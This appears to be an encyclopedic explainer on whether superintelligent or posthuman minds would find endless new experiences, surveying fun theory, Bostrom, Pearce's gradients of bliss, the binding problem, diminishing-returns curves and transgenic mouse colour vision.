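# Would superintelligence open endless new experiences, and do minds gain less and less from more intelligence?

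## Background: experience, intelligence and diminishing returns

Some philosophers and futurists think minds far larger and more capable than ours could one day exist, probably on computer hardware. They disagree about what such minds would gain from their size. A mind might keep finding new and better experiences for as long as it grew, or the gains might shrink, perhaps to almost nothing, long before it ran out of room to grow. The answer matters for the long-term future because a civilisation with vast amounts of energy and matter would have to choose what kinds of minds to build with them.

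The subject has a small literature. The field of fun theory grew out of essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and 2009. GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory*, a reference page from an online community interested in rationality and AI, lists "Will we ever run out of fun?" among the field's questions. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do and experience in a "solved world", where technology has made human effort unnecessary for any practical purpose. Boredom is the obvious worry in both cases, and critics of life extension have long used it as an argument against living for centuries.

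### The main terms

Bostrom's 2006 definition describes a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most brilliant people at almost everything, from creative work in science to wise judgement and dealing with others. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes this definition as the canonical one. It allows any physical form, from a digital computer to cultured brain tissue, and leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious, so a system could meet the definition without having any experiences.

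A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It might be a successor to today's machine-learning systems, or a detailed simulation of a brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, only for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The broader definition is safer where the capacity for experience is in dispute.

A posthuman is a being whose mental capacities far exceed those of any present human. Bostrom's (2008) *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* defines the term slightly more broadly, to include any being that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain, without new technology, in healthy lifespan, cognition or emotion. A person with an ordinary mind who stayed vigorous for 500 years would qualify. The mental capacities are the ones relevant to new experiences.

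Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. *Qualia*, Michael Tye's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of running one's fingers over sandpaper and smelling a skunk. There is something it is like to have each of these experiences. Few people deny that qualia exist in this broad sense. Philosophers who do deny it often use a narrower definition, which also requires qualia to be non-physical and impossible to put into words.

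The question assumes that large artificial minds could have experiences. Some philosophers dispute this because they think consciousness is biological and can't arise in silicon. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that computers capable of experience are possible in principle, though the survey probably drew too many people who already took the idea seriously.

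### Four questions that people run together

"Would superintelligence open endless new experiences?" sounds like one question. It contains at least four:

1. Is the space of experiences, meaning the set of all experiences that some possible mind could have, unlimited?
2. Does more intelligence give a mind access to more of that space?
3. Are the new experiences worth more than the old ones?
4. Can one mind physically grow large enough to have them?

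Arguments about the extent of possible experience usually start from an analogy with other animals. Chimpanzees lack the mental capacity to understand what it is like to be human, with our philosophies and complicated societies. Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values* that we probably stand in the same position towards posthumans, and that the thoughts and feelings open to us are presumably a tiny part of what is possible. This is a reasonable case for thinking the range of possible experiences is large, but it doesn't show that the range is endless. Even an endless series of new experiences could be boring, as hearing the whole numbers read aloud forever would be for almost everyone.

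Even if new kinds of experience are possible, intelligence alone may not give access to them. The chimpanzee analogy can mislead here because it makes intelligence look like the only thing missing. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a rose, she seems to learn what red looks like. Philosophers argue about whether she learns a new fact or only gains abilities, such as imagining and recognising red, but either way, her brilliance had not given her the experience while she was inside. Bostrom gives the more everyday example of children, who find it very hard to understand why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. A cleverer child would presumably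 find it just as hard. If some experiences require new senses or new emotional machinery, a mind could become enormously more intelligent without gaining access to them.

New experiences also differ in worth, and some could be new kinds of misery. Bostrom claims only that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, since others could be wretched. Even among good experiences, the differences may be very large. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a preliminary survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half put the ratio at two to one or higher. Intensity is only a rough guide to worth, and people may be poor at estimating such ratios, but the answers suggest that even people's most intense experiences differ considerably in intensity. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open how high the upper limit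 might be for more complex and more powerful minds.

A mind could also gain a great deal from having the same pleasure every day, if that pleasure were intense enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that evolution had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while a single meal affects those chances far less. On this argument, engineers who designed a mind from scratch could make its pleasures as intense as the worst human torments.

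The last of the four questions is about physics and engineering. In this debate, the size of a mind means the computing resources it uses, not its physical diameter. Shulman and Bostrom consider minds ranging from insect-like ones to superintelligences with more computational throughput than the entire present human population. More computing usually takes up more room, though, and signals need time to cross it, a delay called latency. If latency keeps every mind fairly small, there could be a rich and valuable space of experiences that no mind ever gets far into.

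### Shrinking gains and ceilings

Returns diminish when each further unit of input adds less than the one before. The total does not have to level off as a result, though many people assume it must.

If the value a mind gets from its resources is the base-ten logarithm of those resources, then ten units of resources yield 1 unit of value, a hundred yield 2, and a thousand yield 3. Each further unit of value requires multiplying its resources by ten. Value might instead follow a curve that levels off, such as 5 × (1 − 1/R), where R is the amount of resources.

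| Resources (R) | Value on the logarithmic curve | Value on the levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4.995 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 4.9995 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 4.99995 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 4.999995 |

Both curves show diminishing returns, but the logarithm has no ceiling. It reaches any level of value with some finite amount of resources. A value of 50, for example, takes a number of units written as 1 followed by fifty zeros. The levelling curve is bounded, which means that it never exceeds a fixed ceiling, and it stays below 5 however many resources are added. It is ahead at first, so an observer who had only met minds with fewer than 10,000 units would think it much the better of the two, and would be wrong for nearly all larger amounts.

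Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. If you add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total approaches 1 but never passes it. If you add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the amounts also shrink towards zero, but the total passes 1 at the third term, 2 at the tenth and 3 at the thirtieth, and eventually passes any number. Anyone who believes in a ceiling therefore needs a further argument that the gains shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

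Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the same distinction for the value of whole worlds. They call a moral view bounded if no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of positive value, even in theory. Views on which value grows more slowly than resources may or may not be bounded in this sense. (On what they call linear views, the best achievable value simply grows in proportion to resources.)

In practice, whether value has a ceiling can matter little. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that our civilisation could ever affect at 20 billion. On the logarithmic curve above, a mind that went from using one galaxy to using all of them would gain about 10.3 units of value, roughly what it had gained in growing from 1 unit of resources to 20 billion. Value on this curve has no ceiling, but that gain is small for such a large increase in resources. If value instead had a ceiling far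 above anything attainable, it would rise almost in a straight line over the whole range that any real civilisation could explore. The prospects of a real mind therefore depend on where the curve starts to flatten compared with the resources it could get.

Whether returns diminish also depends on which input is measured. If each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing power as the last, and each adds the same amount to the value of the mind's life, then returns to computing power diminish steeply while returns to intelligence stay constant. Two people could disagree about whether returns diminish only because one is thinking of computing power and the other of intelligence.

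### Solving problems and living well

Returns to intelligence are the extra performance or value that extra intelligence brings. Performance is measured by problems solved, whereas the value of a life, as Bostrom uses the phrase, is how well the life goes for the one who lives it. He contrasts someone who dies at 15 from a painful illness, after years of poverty and isolation, with someone who has 80 years of joy, friendship and worthwhile achievement. The two people can have equal moral status even though the value of their lives is very different.

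Most of what economists and AI researchers have written about diminishing returns to intelligence concerns performance. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reprints a passage in which Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence to an air force's pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes run out. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence saturation and the future of work* uses the same idea in an economic model, where returns to intelligence saturate because production also needs physical inputs. The AI researcher François Chollet goes further and thinks that intelligence itself has an optimal limit. In a passage quoted by the economics newsletter Noahpinion, he says that increasing intelligence is less like "making the tower taller" than "making the ball rounder".

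All of them could be right about performance without showing anything about how good a life is. A chess program can beat every human player, but if it has no experiences, it may not have a life that can go well or badly. A mind with the intense pleasures that Shulman and Bostrom imagine could have a wonderful life without solving any problems.

There is less evidence about value. Bostrom observes that $100 means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, and argues that improvements in mental ability show no similar decline. He thinks gifted musicians are, if anything, keener than other people to become more musical. To rule out money and fame as motives, he imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books, instruments and paints, and guesses that the most talented would work at least as hard on their talents as the others. He admits that this rests on anecdote and personal observation,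 and that the talented may simply be the people who cared most to begin with. He also says it would be hard to determine whether the gains at higher levels are constant, shrinking or growing. His argument gives some reason to expect benefits to continue a little beyond the human range, but much less reason to expect them a million times beyond it.

Studies of how people rate their own lives are less encouraging. *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing* uses data from a British study that has followed children into adulthood. Participants who later got a university degree had scored about 112 on an intelligence test at age eight, against 99 for the rest. As adults, both groups reported the same average happiness, 4.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. The graduates were somewhat more satisfied with their lives, at 24.8 against 23.1 on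 a scale from 5 to 35, but other advantages of having a degree could explain this. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a review of earlier research, also reports only a very weak relationship between general ability and life satisfaction.

These results don't refute Bostrom, who was writing about the rewards of particular abilities, not overall contentment. People may also judge their lives against what they have come to expect, so a richer life might not get a higher score. And the differences in ability between people are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a superintelligence. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a smarter mind automatically has a better life.

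### Four views

Yudkowsky and others hold that a growing mind never runs out of new things to experience. They argue that its fun space, the set of activities it could find new and absorbing, grows along with it. Some writers expect the largest gains to come from new kinds of feeling, including emotions that human brains cannot produce. More pessimistic writers think that worthwhile novelty runs out, even if trivial variations go on forever. Others reply that a good life does not need endless novelty.

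## The view that growing minds never run out of new things to experience

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) tried to show that a mind with infinite time could have infinite fun without being rewired to enjoy repetition. One inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough to answer the worry about boredom, so he chose puzzles, which most people would recognise as fun, rather than trying to define fun in general. He has since marked the essay obsolete and points readers to his later series, which keeps the central argument.

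### Learning uses up fun

The kind of fun he picked is solving a complex, unfamiliar problem that breaks down into smaller problems, which break down further in turn. His example is a Rubik's Cube in the hands of an intelligent person who has never seen anything like one. In *Complex Novelty*, an essay of 2008, he describes what such a person can learn from it. One discovery is that some sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave nearly everything else in place. Another is parity, a mathematical property that legal moves preserve, which makes some arrangements of the pieces impossible to reach. (As a child, Yudkowsky tried on and off for months to solve a Cube that had no solution, because somebody had taken it apart and put it back together wrongly.)

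Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* roughly defines a new problem as one that contains something to learn that earlier insights don't cover. A second scrambled Rubik's Cube is less fun than the first because, although a Cube has about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, they are all more or less the same puzzle to someone who knows the method.

This seems to imply that minds would have more fun if they were less intelligent. More intelligent minds generalise better, so they learn the lessons faster and recognise more new problems as versions of old ones. A human who has mastered the ordinary Cube might be thrilled by a four-dimensional version, while a more intelligent mind might see at once that it already knew the answer. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore any human.

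Yudkowsky answers that a chimpanzee can't understand the Rubik's Cube at all. For any mind, the interesting problems lie in a band between the trivial and the impossible. As the mind learns, some problems leave the band because they become too easy, and others enter it because they become solvable. For example, inventing group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is easier for someone who has already solved a Cube. A larger or better-designed brain moves the band further than learning alone could. A growing mind therefore loses some of its old amusements, but it gains more than it loses if the band widens as it moves up.

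Bostrom doubts that a growing mind has to lose its old amusements. He points out that someone who has learnt to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in a folk song. If he is right, a growing mind could add new pleasures and keep many of the old ones.

A very advanced mind might also spoil its fun by inspecting its own workings completely and seeing nothing but dull mechanical steps. Yudkowsky imagines a woman called Carol who carries out, by hand, the individual operations of a computer running a superintelligence that is having fun. Carol would soon be bored, but the superintelligence needn't be, just as a person isn't bored by their visual cortex doing the same kind of processing all day. Its designers could make it able to get bored with its projects but not with its machinery.

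Abstract puzzles might still not hold anyone's interest for a million years. Yudkowsky thinks a mind would need feelings that accompany the work at every level, such as growing anticipation as it got closer to solving each subproblem. Eating works somewhat like this, since people enjoy the smell, the taste and the chewing rather than getting a single burst of pleasure per calorie. He admits that a drive to solve Cubes would be arbitrary, but he thinks the human taste for fat is too. A long enough life would exhaust even the enormous number of possible meals, and he hopes the same isn't true of problems.

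### How fast fun space might grow

Yudkowsky conjectured in 2002 that "the size of fun space grows exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence". If each step up in intelligence doubled a mind's fun space, for example, ten steps would multiply it by about a thousand and twenty steps by about a million. He was answering people who feared the reverse, that each equal addition to fun would require multiplying intelligence. He thought this fear didn't fit what happened when our ancestors went from ape to human, but he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove his conjecture.

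Part of this view is easy to prove. There are 2^N different strings of N bits, so the number of problems you can describe grows exponentially with the length of the description. But most of those strings are gibberish, and many of the rest describe problems that are hopelessly hard or offer nothing new to learn. Nobody knows how fast the number of interesting problems grows. They could be a tiny fraction of the total, just as the Rubik's Cube has 43 quintillion arrangements but perhaps only a few dozen real lessons.

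The conjecture also requires a unit of intelligence, and no agreed unit applies to chimpanzees, people and superintelligences alike. If you measure intelligence by the logarithm of the number of problems a mind can enjoy, the conjecture is true by definition, but on a different scale it could be false. Asking how fun space grows with the size of a mind is clearer.

In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky argues that even very slow growth in fun space would be enough. If it grew only as N², where N is a mind's size in bits, it would still hold far more than the mind could get through before it was ready to grow again. As a rough illustration, suppose a mind with a quadrillion bits of memory could enjoy N², or 10^30, problems. At one problem per second, they would last more than two trillion times the present age of the universe. The conversion rate from bits to problems is invented, and a bad enough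 rate would ruin the result, but the optimistic view still doesn't require exponential growth.

The size of a fun space mostly determines how long the fun lasts. A library of ten million books will occupy a reader for longer than a library of ten thousand, but it may not make tonight's book any better, except by giving the reader more to choose from.

Yudkowsky also considers how fun space might collapse. There may be only a limited number of insights as deep as parity. A mind would learn those first, then shallower ones, until only trivial facts were left, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He replies that any list of the deep insights known so far must be finite, so a finite list doesn't show that there are no more to find. This is correct, but it doesn't show that there are endless deep insights either.

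Yudkowsky finds more positive evidence in the Busy Beaver numbers. The Nth of these is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (an idealised computer) with N internal states can take before it stops, starting from a blank memory and ignoring machines that never stop. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. No program can compute the whole sequence, and it eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. Each new record-holding machine therefore seems to do something that couldn't have been predicted from any summary of the earlier ones. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and it's hard to see how it could be conclusive, since the results of endless coin tosses are also unpredictable and almost nobody would want to watch them.

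In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, the writer Venkatesh Rao blames the fear that minds will run out of interesting thoughts on what he calls the lump-of-thinking fallacy. Economists use "lump of labour" for the false belief that the world contains a fixed amount of work. Rao thinks people who see intelligence purely as a tool make the same mistake about thinking, and forget that people also think for pleasure. This may explain why people so readily fear running out, but it doesn't settle whether they would.

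### Chimpanzees, humans and culture

The only real data point is the comparison with chimpanzees. In *Better and Better*, a 2009 essay also known as *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky argues that humans can have "much more than four times as much fun as chimpanzees" with only about four times the brain volume. He concludes that fun grows faster than brain size, though probably no faster than exponentially. (The same essay estimates how soon a mind that demanded steady percentage growth would run out of atoms.)

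Suppose, purely for illustration, that humans have 64 times as much fun. At least three very different curves fit both species:

| Brain size (chimpanzee = 1) | Fun grows as the cube of size | Fun grows exponentially | Fun levels off at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 (human) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 512 | 16,384 | 96 |
| 40 | 64,000 | about 3 × 10^23 | 99.99 |

On the last curve, humans already have nearly two-thirds of all the fun any mind could have. The comparison with chimpanzees can't rule that out, because it shows only that fun grew faster than brain size over one stretch of the curve, and a curve can rise steeply before it flattens.

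The comparison may not be quite fair to chimpanzees either, because humans do the counting. We know our own pastimes in detail but tend to lump a chimpanzee's alliances and quarrels together as "social behaviour". Even so, it is hard to believe that chimpanzees have anything to match chess, opera and algebra.

Brain size may not explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. An elephant's brain is about three times as big as a human's, but elephants don't seem to have three times as much to do. People living 10,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no chess, opera or algebra. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) observe in *Artificial Fun* that the range of fun open to humans has grown greatly over history because technology has provided new things to do and more free time to do them. Language and accumulated culture could therefore account for much of the gap between humans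 and chimpanzees, in which case we can learn little from the four-to-one ratio of their brain volumes.

Yudkowsky considers this problem in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his outline of a 2013 paper. He asks how much of the gap in performance comes from humans being individually smarter and how much from a one-time transition among our ancestors. He also suggests that most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, a much earlier relative, was probably "improved software", meaning better-organised brains. Both points weaken his earlier argument from brain volume.

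Our ancestors may have gained most of their new fun by crossing a single threshold, when they became able to pass on what they had learned. If so, a mind four times our size may not find a second threshold like it. But culture can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra. Most plausibly, a brain has to be good enough to absorb a culture, which then supplies most of the novelty. A larger mind would then gain a great deal if it could take in a much richer culture than humans can, but much less if it had only ours.

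### Mapping minds to the fun they can reach

Ziesche and Yampolskiy also tried to state the question formally. They represent each possible mind and each piece of information as a string of digits. A function, fun(mind, information), is true if the mind can turn the information into knowledge and either the information is new to it ("novelty fun") or it enjoys working the information out, whether or not it is new ("process fun"). A biologist who discovers a new beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun, while washing the dishes usually provides neither kind. When Euler found a new proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, about 2,000 years after Euclid's, he already knew the result, so any fun he had was process fun.

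This gives an infinite table, with a row for every possible mind and a column for every possible piece of information. An entry in a human's row is "false" if the material is too difficult or the person lacks the time or resources to reach it. A longer life or a better brain would turn some of those entries to "true". Ziesche and Yampolskiy expect enhanced minds to lose some process fun because many old challenges will be too easy. But they expect these minds to gain access to so much new information that the added novelty fun will more than make up for the loss.

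A mind has endless fun available if its row contains infinitely many "true" entries. Ziesche and Yampolskiy can't prove that any human's row does, and think it almost certain that not every human's does. They also can't prove that the table as a whole contains infinitely many. But the optimists could be right even if every row had only finitely many "true" entries, because a growing mind moves from row to row. It could go on having fun forever if the number of "true" entries per row grew fast enough that it never ran out.

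The formula is too broad because it counts anything new that a mind learns as fun, including the product of 845 and 109. Endless facts would then almost guarantee endless fun. Ziesche and Yampolskiy acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that people find many new things boring, so the formula needs another condition to limit it to the new things that a given mind would enjoy. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how many pieces of information would meet that condition.

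### Whether a larger space contains better lives

Without relying on puzzles, Bostrom argues that far more ways of living are open to beings with posthuman capacities than to beings with human ones. A longer life can take more possible courses, and a more powerful mind can think thoughts and appreciate musical structures that no human could. In *Transhumanist Values*, he says we lack the brainpower to visualise a 200-dimensional sphere or to read every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recall and understanding. He asks why anyone should suppose that the best lives are all among those open to beings with human capacities.

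In his analogy, a tribe has lived in a deep, narrow valley for as long as anyone remembers. One day a sage comes down from the mountain ridge and describes plains, lakes, forests and the sea, stretching to the horizon. The tribe hasn't explored any of it, but could reasonably expect so much land to contain resources of enormous value.

The analogy makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because the sage has seen the land he describes, while nobody has yet observed posthuman life. The sage also reports types of terrain that the tribe presumably knows to be useful.

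The size of the range of possible lives gives this view some support. If the value of different lives varied at random along a bell curve, the best of 100 would typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from 100 lives to a million would therefore not quite double the best one's lead over the average. If a few lives were enormously better than all the others, the best one could improve almost in proportion to the number of options. If value had a fixed ceiling, the best one would soon almost stop improving. It is reasonable to expect a much larger range of lives to contain something better, but expecting something *vastly* better requires knowing how value is distributed across that range, which nobody knows.

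The lives that humans lead aren't a random sample either. People have spent thousands of years looking for good ways to live, and evolution shaped our tastes to suit the options we had, so an enormous number of strange new options might include few that appeal to us. Bostrom replies by drawing on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking. Some posthuman goods could therefore be values for us already, even though we can't yet appreciate them. This shows that our present tastes don't settle what is a value for us, but it doesn't give us a way to find out which posthuman goods would meet Lewis's conditions.

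Bostrom can conceive of pleasures far beyond any human experience while also holding that our imaginations are too limited to grasp them, though a reader commenting on The New Atlantis' *Does Anybody Seriously Think We Can Do Better than This?* called this a contradiction. Similarly, a mathematician can use a formula to calculate the volume of a 200-dimensional sphere without being able to picture one. But Bostrom has nothing like that formula for the pleasures. He describes his argument as defeasible, meaning that further information or better reasoning could overturn it.

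### Whether thinking can run out

In *An Advent of Thought*, a set of notes on the AI Alignment Forum, Kaarel (2025) argues that discovery has no end. The first thesis is that thinking "can only be infinitesimally understood", meaning that however much anyone learns about how to think, there will always be more to learn.

Kaarel calls an endeavour infinite if, after any finite amount of progress, the genuine novelty still to come is greater than all the novelty so far. Pressing a button every day for ever doesn't count, and neither does a task with infinitely many parts whose importance shrinks so quickly that the total is finite. This definition is demanding, but it suits the present question because it excludes the trivial variations that worry the pessimists.

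The argument starts from mathematics, which Kaarel takes to be infinite in this sense. If an endeavour is infinite, so is the task of working out how best to do it. Working out how to do mathematics is part of working out how to think, so understanding thinking must be infinite too. These steps are fairly plausible if you accept the starting point. But Kaarel admits to giving little justification for the claim about mathematics, which rests mainly on the impression that far more remains to be understood than has been so far. In the comments on *An Advent of Thought*, Kaarel gives a probability of about 93% that this is the right general attitude to thinking.

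Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected there that a finite learning algorithm can find all these endless things. The human genome builds one into every brain, and Byrnes doubts that any mathematics is forever beyond humans, except for "humdrum reasons" such as having too few neurons to hold enough complexity at once. Yudkowsky attributes a similar belief to the novelist Greg Egan, that humans can understand anything that can be understood. Another commenter replied that a chimpanzee would never discover general relativity, whatever evidence you showed it, and that humans might have similar blind spots without knowing it.

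This dispute matters less for growing minds than it seems. Byrnes accepts that the supply of things to learn is infinite, or practically infinite. A larger mind would also escape the limitation of having too few neurons, so his humdrum exception could leave such a mind a great deal to discover.

A more serious difficulty is that experiences can stay equally new while each adds less value than the last. One commenter imagined an endless series of puzzles, each as novel as the last, in a game that awards half a point for the first puzzle, a quarter for the second and so on, so that the score never reaches one. Kaarel accepts that whether an endeavour is infinite depends on how you measure progress. A mind that valued its discoveries the way this game scores puzzles could go on learning for ever, but its first two discoveries would give it three-quarters of all the value it could ever get.

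## The view that the largest gains lie in new kinds of feeling

The optimists about fun space are mostly interested in new things to think about. The British philosopher David Pearce, best known for arguing that biotechnology should abolish suffering, thinks new things to feel matter much more, and he doesn't expect intelligence alone to provide them. A brilliant person blind since birth can't work out what red looks like by reasoning, and Pearce believes all humans are similarly blind to nearly all possible kinds of experience.

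### What intelligence tests leave out

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) complains that IQ tests measure skill with patterns, rules, mathematics and language, but not experience. His broader ideal, full-spectrum superintelligence, would combine these skills with a unified self, a single experienced world, an understanding of other minds from the inside and a sense of what matters. It would also have to navigate many kinds of consciousness, from dreams to a bat's echolocation. Faster computers clearly help with the skills IQ tests measure, but Pearce doubts that they help much with the rest.

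This is partly a dispute about the word "superintelligence". A machine that cured every disease and proved every theorem might well be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, even if Pearce would call it something else. Pearce uses a broader definition because experiences are part of the natural world, and a mind that could never find out what pain is like would be ignorant of something real and important.

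Pearce points out that agony and blind panic are among our most intense experiences and also among the oldest in evolutionary terms. The mental processes behind grammar are recent and sophisticated, yet we barely feel them working. Many people assume that consciousness becomes more intense as intelligence rises, but if more sophisticated thinking doesn't feel more intense in humans, a far more intelligent mind might not feel anything more strongly than we do.

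Pearce thinks new feelings will come from new kinds of brain. When surgeons stimulate one cluster of nerve cells with an electrode, the patient may see a colour. Stimulating a cluster that looks only slightly different may make the patient hear a snatch of music or find everything hilarious. Pearce infers that engineers who altered the genes and chemistry of brain cells could produce feelings that nobody has ever had. Natural selection could not reach most of these states, because the organisms at every intermediate step would have had to survive and reproduce, but genetic engineers could skip those steps. He thinks the only way to learn what such a state is like is to build the brain that produces it and experience it firsthand.

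He illustrates the difficulty with a tribe whose members have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, which he insists are profoundly important. Sighted people know he is right. But he has no words for what he saw and can't use it to do anything, so the rest of the tribe think he has gone mad.

Pearce suggests there may be more than a million kinds of experience that differ as much as sight and hearing do. He admits nobody can yet count them, and biologists know of only a modest number of animal senses, so his figure is a guess. Even a very large number of kinds would be finite.

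### Gradients of bliss

Pearce wants these new experiences to be pleasant all the time, but not equally pleasant. He argues that an intelligent agent needs differences in feeling to track how things are going. If it felt equally wonderful whatever happened, it would have no reason to prefer one situation to another. He thinks these differences can remain however high the overall level of feeling is, and he calls this a life based on gradients of bliss.

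Suppose a woman's moods run from −10 to +10, and engineers shift the whole range so that it runs from +20 to +40. If she burns her hand, her mood might drop from +30 to +20. That drop is as large as one from 0 to −10 on her old range, so on Pearce's account she would still pull her hand away. She would also still prefer Mozart to Morrissey, if she did before. But even her lowest mood, +20, would be better than her old maximum of +10.

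People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, which shows how important pain is as a warning. Pearce would keep a warning signal and only make it less unpleasant, but nobody knows whether a drop from ecstasy to delight would make someone pull their hand out of a fire as quickly as agony does.

Pearce's enthusiasm for new feelings is also in tension with his theory of value. He holds that experiences matter because of their "hedonic tone", meaning how pleasant or unpleasant they are. On that theory, seeing a completely new colour would be worth nothing if it felt neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and an old pleasure could be worth as much as a new one of equal strength. He recognises that a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure, seems committed to turning all available matter into uniform bliss (hedonium). The view that the largest gains lie in new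 *kinds* of feeling requires either that new qualities have some worth of their own or that some of them can be more pleasant than any feeling humans have now.

### Whether a computer could have unified experience

When you watch a red ball roll across the floor, different parts of your brain process its colour, shape and motion, yet you experience a single ball. Explaining how this happens is called the binding problem. Brain damage can partly undo the binding, so some patients can see only one object at a time and others can't see movement.

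Pearce argues that ordinary computers can't solve this problem. More than a billion people in China could exchange messages at any speed without becoming a single subject of experience, and he thinks the same is true of a computer's components. He accepts that a brain would also fail to be a single subject if it were only separate neurons exchanging signals. Since our experience plainly is unified, he concludes that the brain must be doing something more. His candidate is quantum coherence, in which the parts of a system share one quantum state that can't be broken down into a separate state for each part.

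If Pearce is right, a superintelligent computer program would have no unified experience, so it could not have any of the new experiences itself. People who tried to upload their minds to computers would not survive the process. Machine superintelligence might still help living brains reach new experiences, since Pearce expects software to test genetic changes in simulation and implants to supply people with knowledge.

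Pearce says that this is not a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the brain's warmth destroys large-scale coherence within about 10^-13 seconds. A nerve impulse lasts ten billion times as long, about a thousandth of a second. Pearce replies that experience could consist of a rapid series of these brief states, with signals from the senses selecting which ones occur. He thinks future laboratory techniques could prove him wrong. For now his view is a conjecture, and he would need to explain why brief coherence creates a mind in warm neurons but not in a warm silicon chip.

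His main opponents are functionalists, who believe that what makes something a pain or a sensation of red is the job it does in a mind, whatever it is made of. On this view, a computer with the right organisation would have feelings. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a version of this conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace your neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. Your behaviour would never change. If chips could not support experience, yours would either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, which seems absurd, or fade gradually. Halfway through, you would sincerely praise a vivid sunset that you could hardly see, even though you were reasoning normally. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that your experience would stay the same.

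Pearce can answer that the story assumes what it needs to prove, that a chip could do everything relevant that a neuron does. If neurons depend on quantum effects that ordinary chips can't reproduce, the patient's behaviour would go wrong during the operation. This reply is fair, but it commits him to predicting that conventional computers will struggle with tasks that animals manage through unified experience, such as moving around a cluttered world in real time and understanding what others intend. In 2012 he could point out that a bumblebee's brain outperformed the best walking robots. Computers have since learned to drive through city traffic and hold long conversations. This is evidence against his claim that such tasks need quantum coherence, although it doesn't show that the computers feel anything.

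Functionalists can also question how much the binding problem proves. Nobody knows how a brain binds its experiences together, as Pearce agrees, so our failure to see how a computer could do it is weak evidence that it can't. The Chinese example has the same weakness. The intuition that a billion people exchanging messages would not form one mind applies almost as strongly to billions of cells exchanging chemicals, which perhaps do form one. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed reject Pearce's conclusion.

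The search for new feelings depends greatly on whether software can have them. Pearce notes that proper trials of genetic changes in long-lived humans would take decades. If software can have feelings, engineers could copy a mind, alter it, run it for a minute and restore the original, thousands of times a day. But if functionalism is true, there might be fewer new feelings to find than Pearce hopes, because a new chemical in the brain would add one only if it also changed what some mental state does.

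### Mice and monkeys with an extra type of cone

People on both sides of this argument can accept that new qualia are possible. The best evidence that anyone has produced a new quale comes from colour vision, because scientists understand the eye well enough to change the signals it sends to the brain. Most humans have three types of cone cell, which respond best to short (S), medium (M) and long (L) wavelengths of light. We see colour because the brain compares their responses. Most other mammals have only two types, so they confuse many colours that humans can tell apart.

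Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and their colleagues gave mice a third type of cone. UC Santa Barbara's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) explains that they replaced the gene for the mouse's M pigment with a human gene for the L pigment. The gene is on the X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off, so a female with one mouse gene and one human gene grows a mixture of M and L cones. The team chose females with roughly equal numbers of each, showed them three lit panels, and rewarded them with a drop of soy milk for picking the one that differed from the other two. Over tens of thousands of tests, the altered mice chose correctly 80% of the time, while normal mice did no better than chance, or one in three.

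Scientific American's *Now You See It* likened the change to swapping a box of 16 crayons for a box of 128. The comparison may reasonably describe how many lights the mice could distinguish, but not how the lights looked to them. A mouse might have experienced a new hue, or it might equally have seen two shades of a familiar colour where it had previously seen one.

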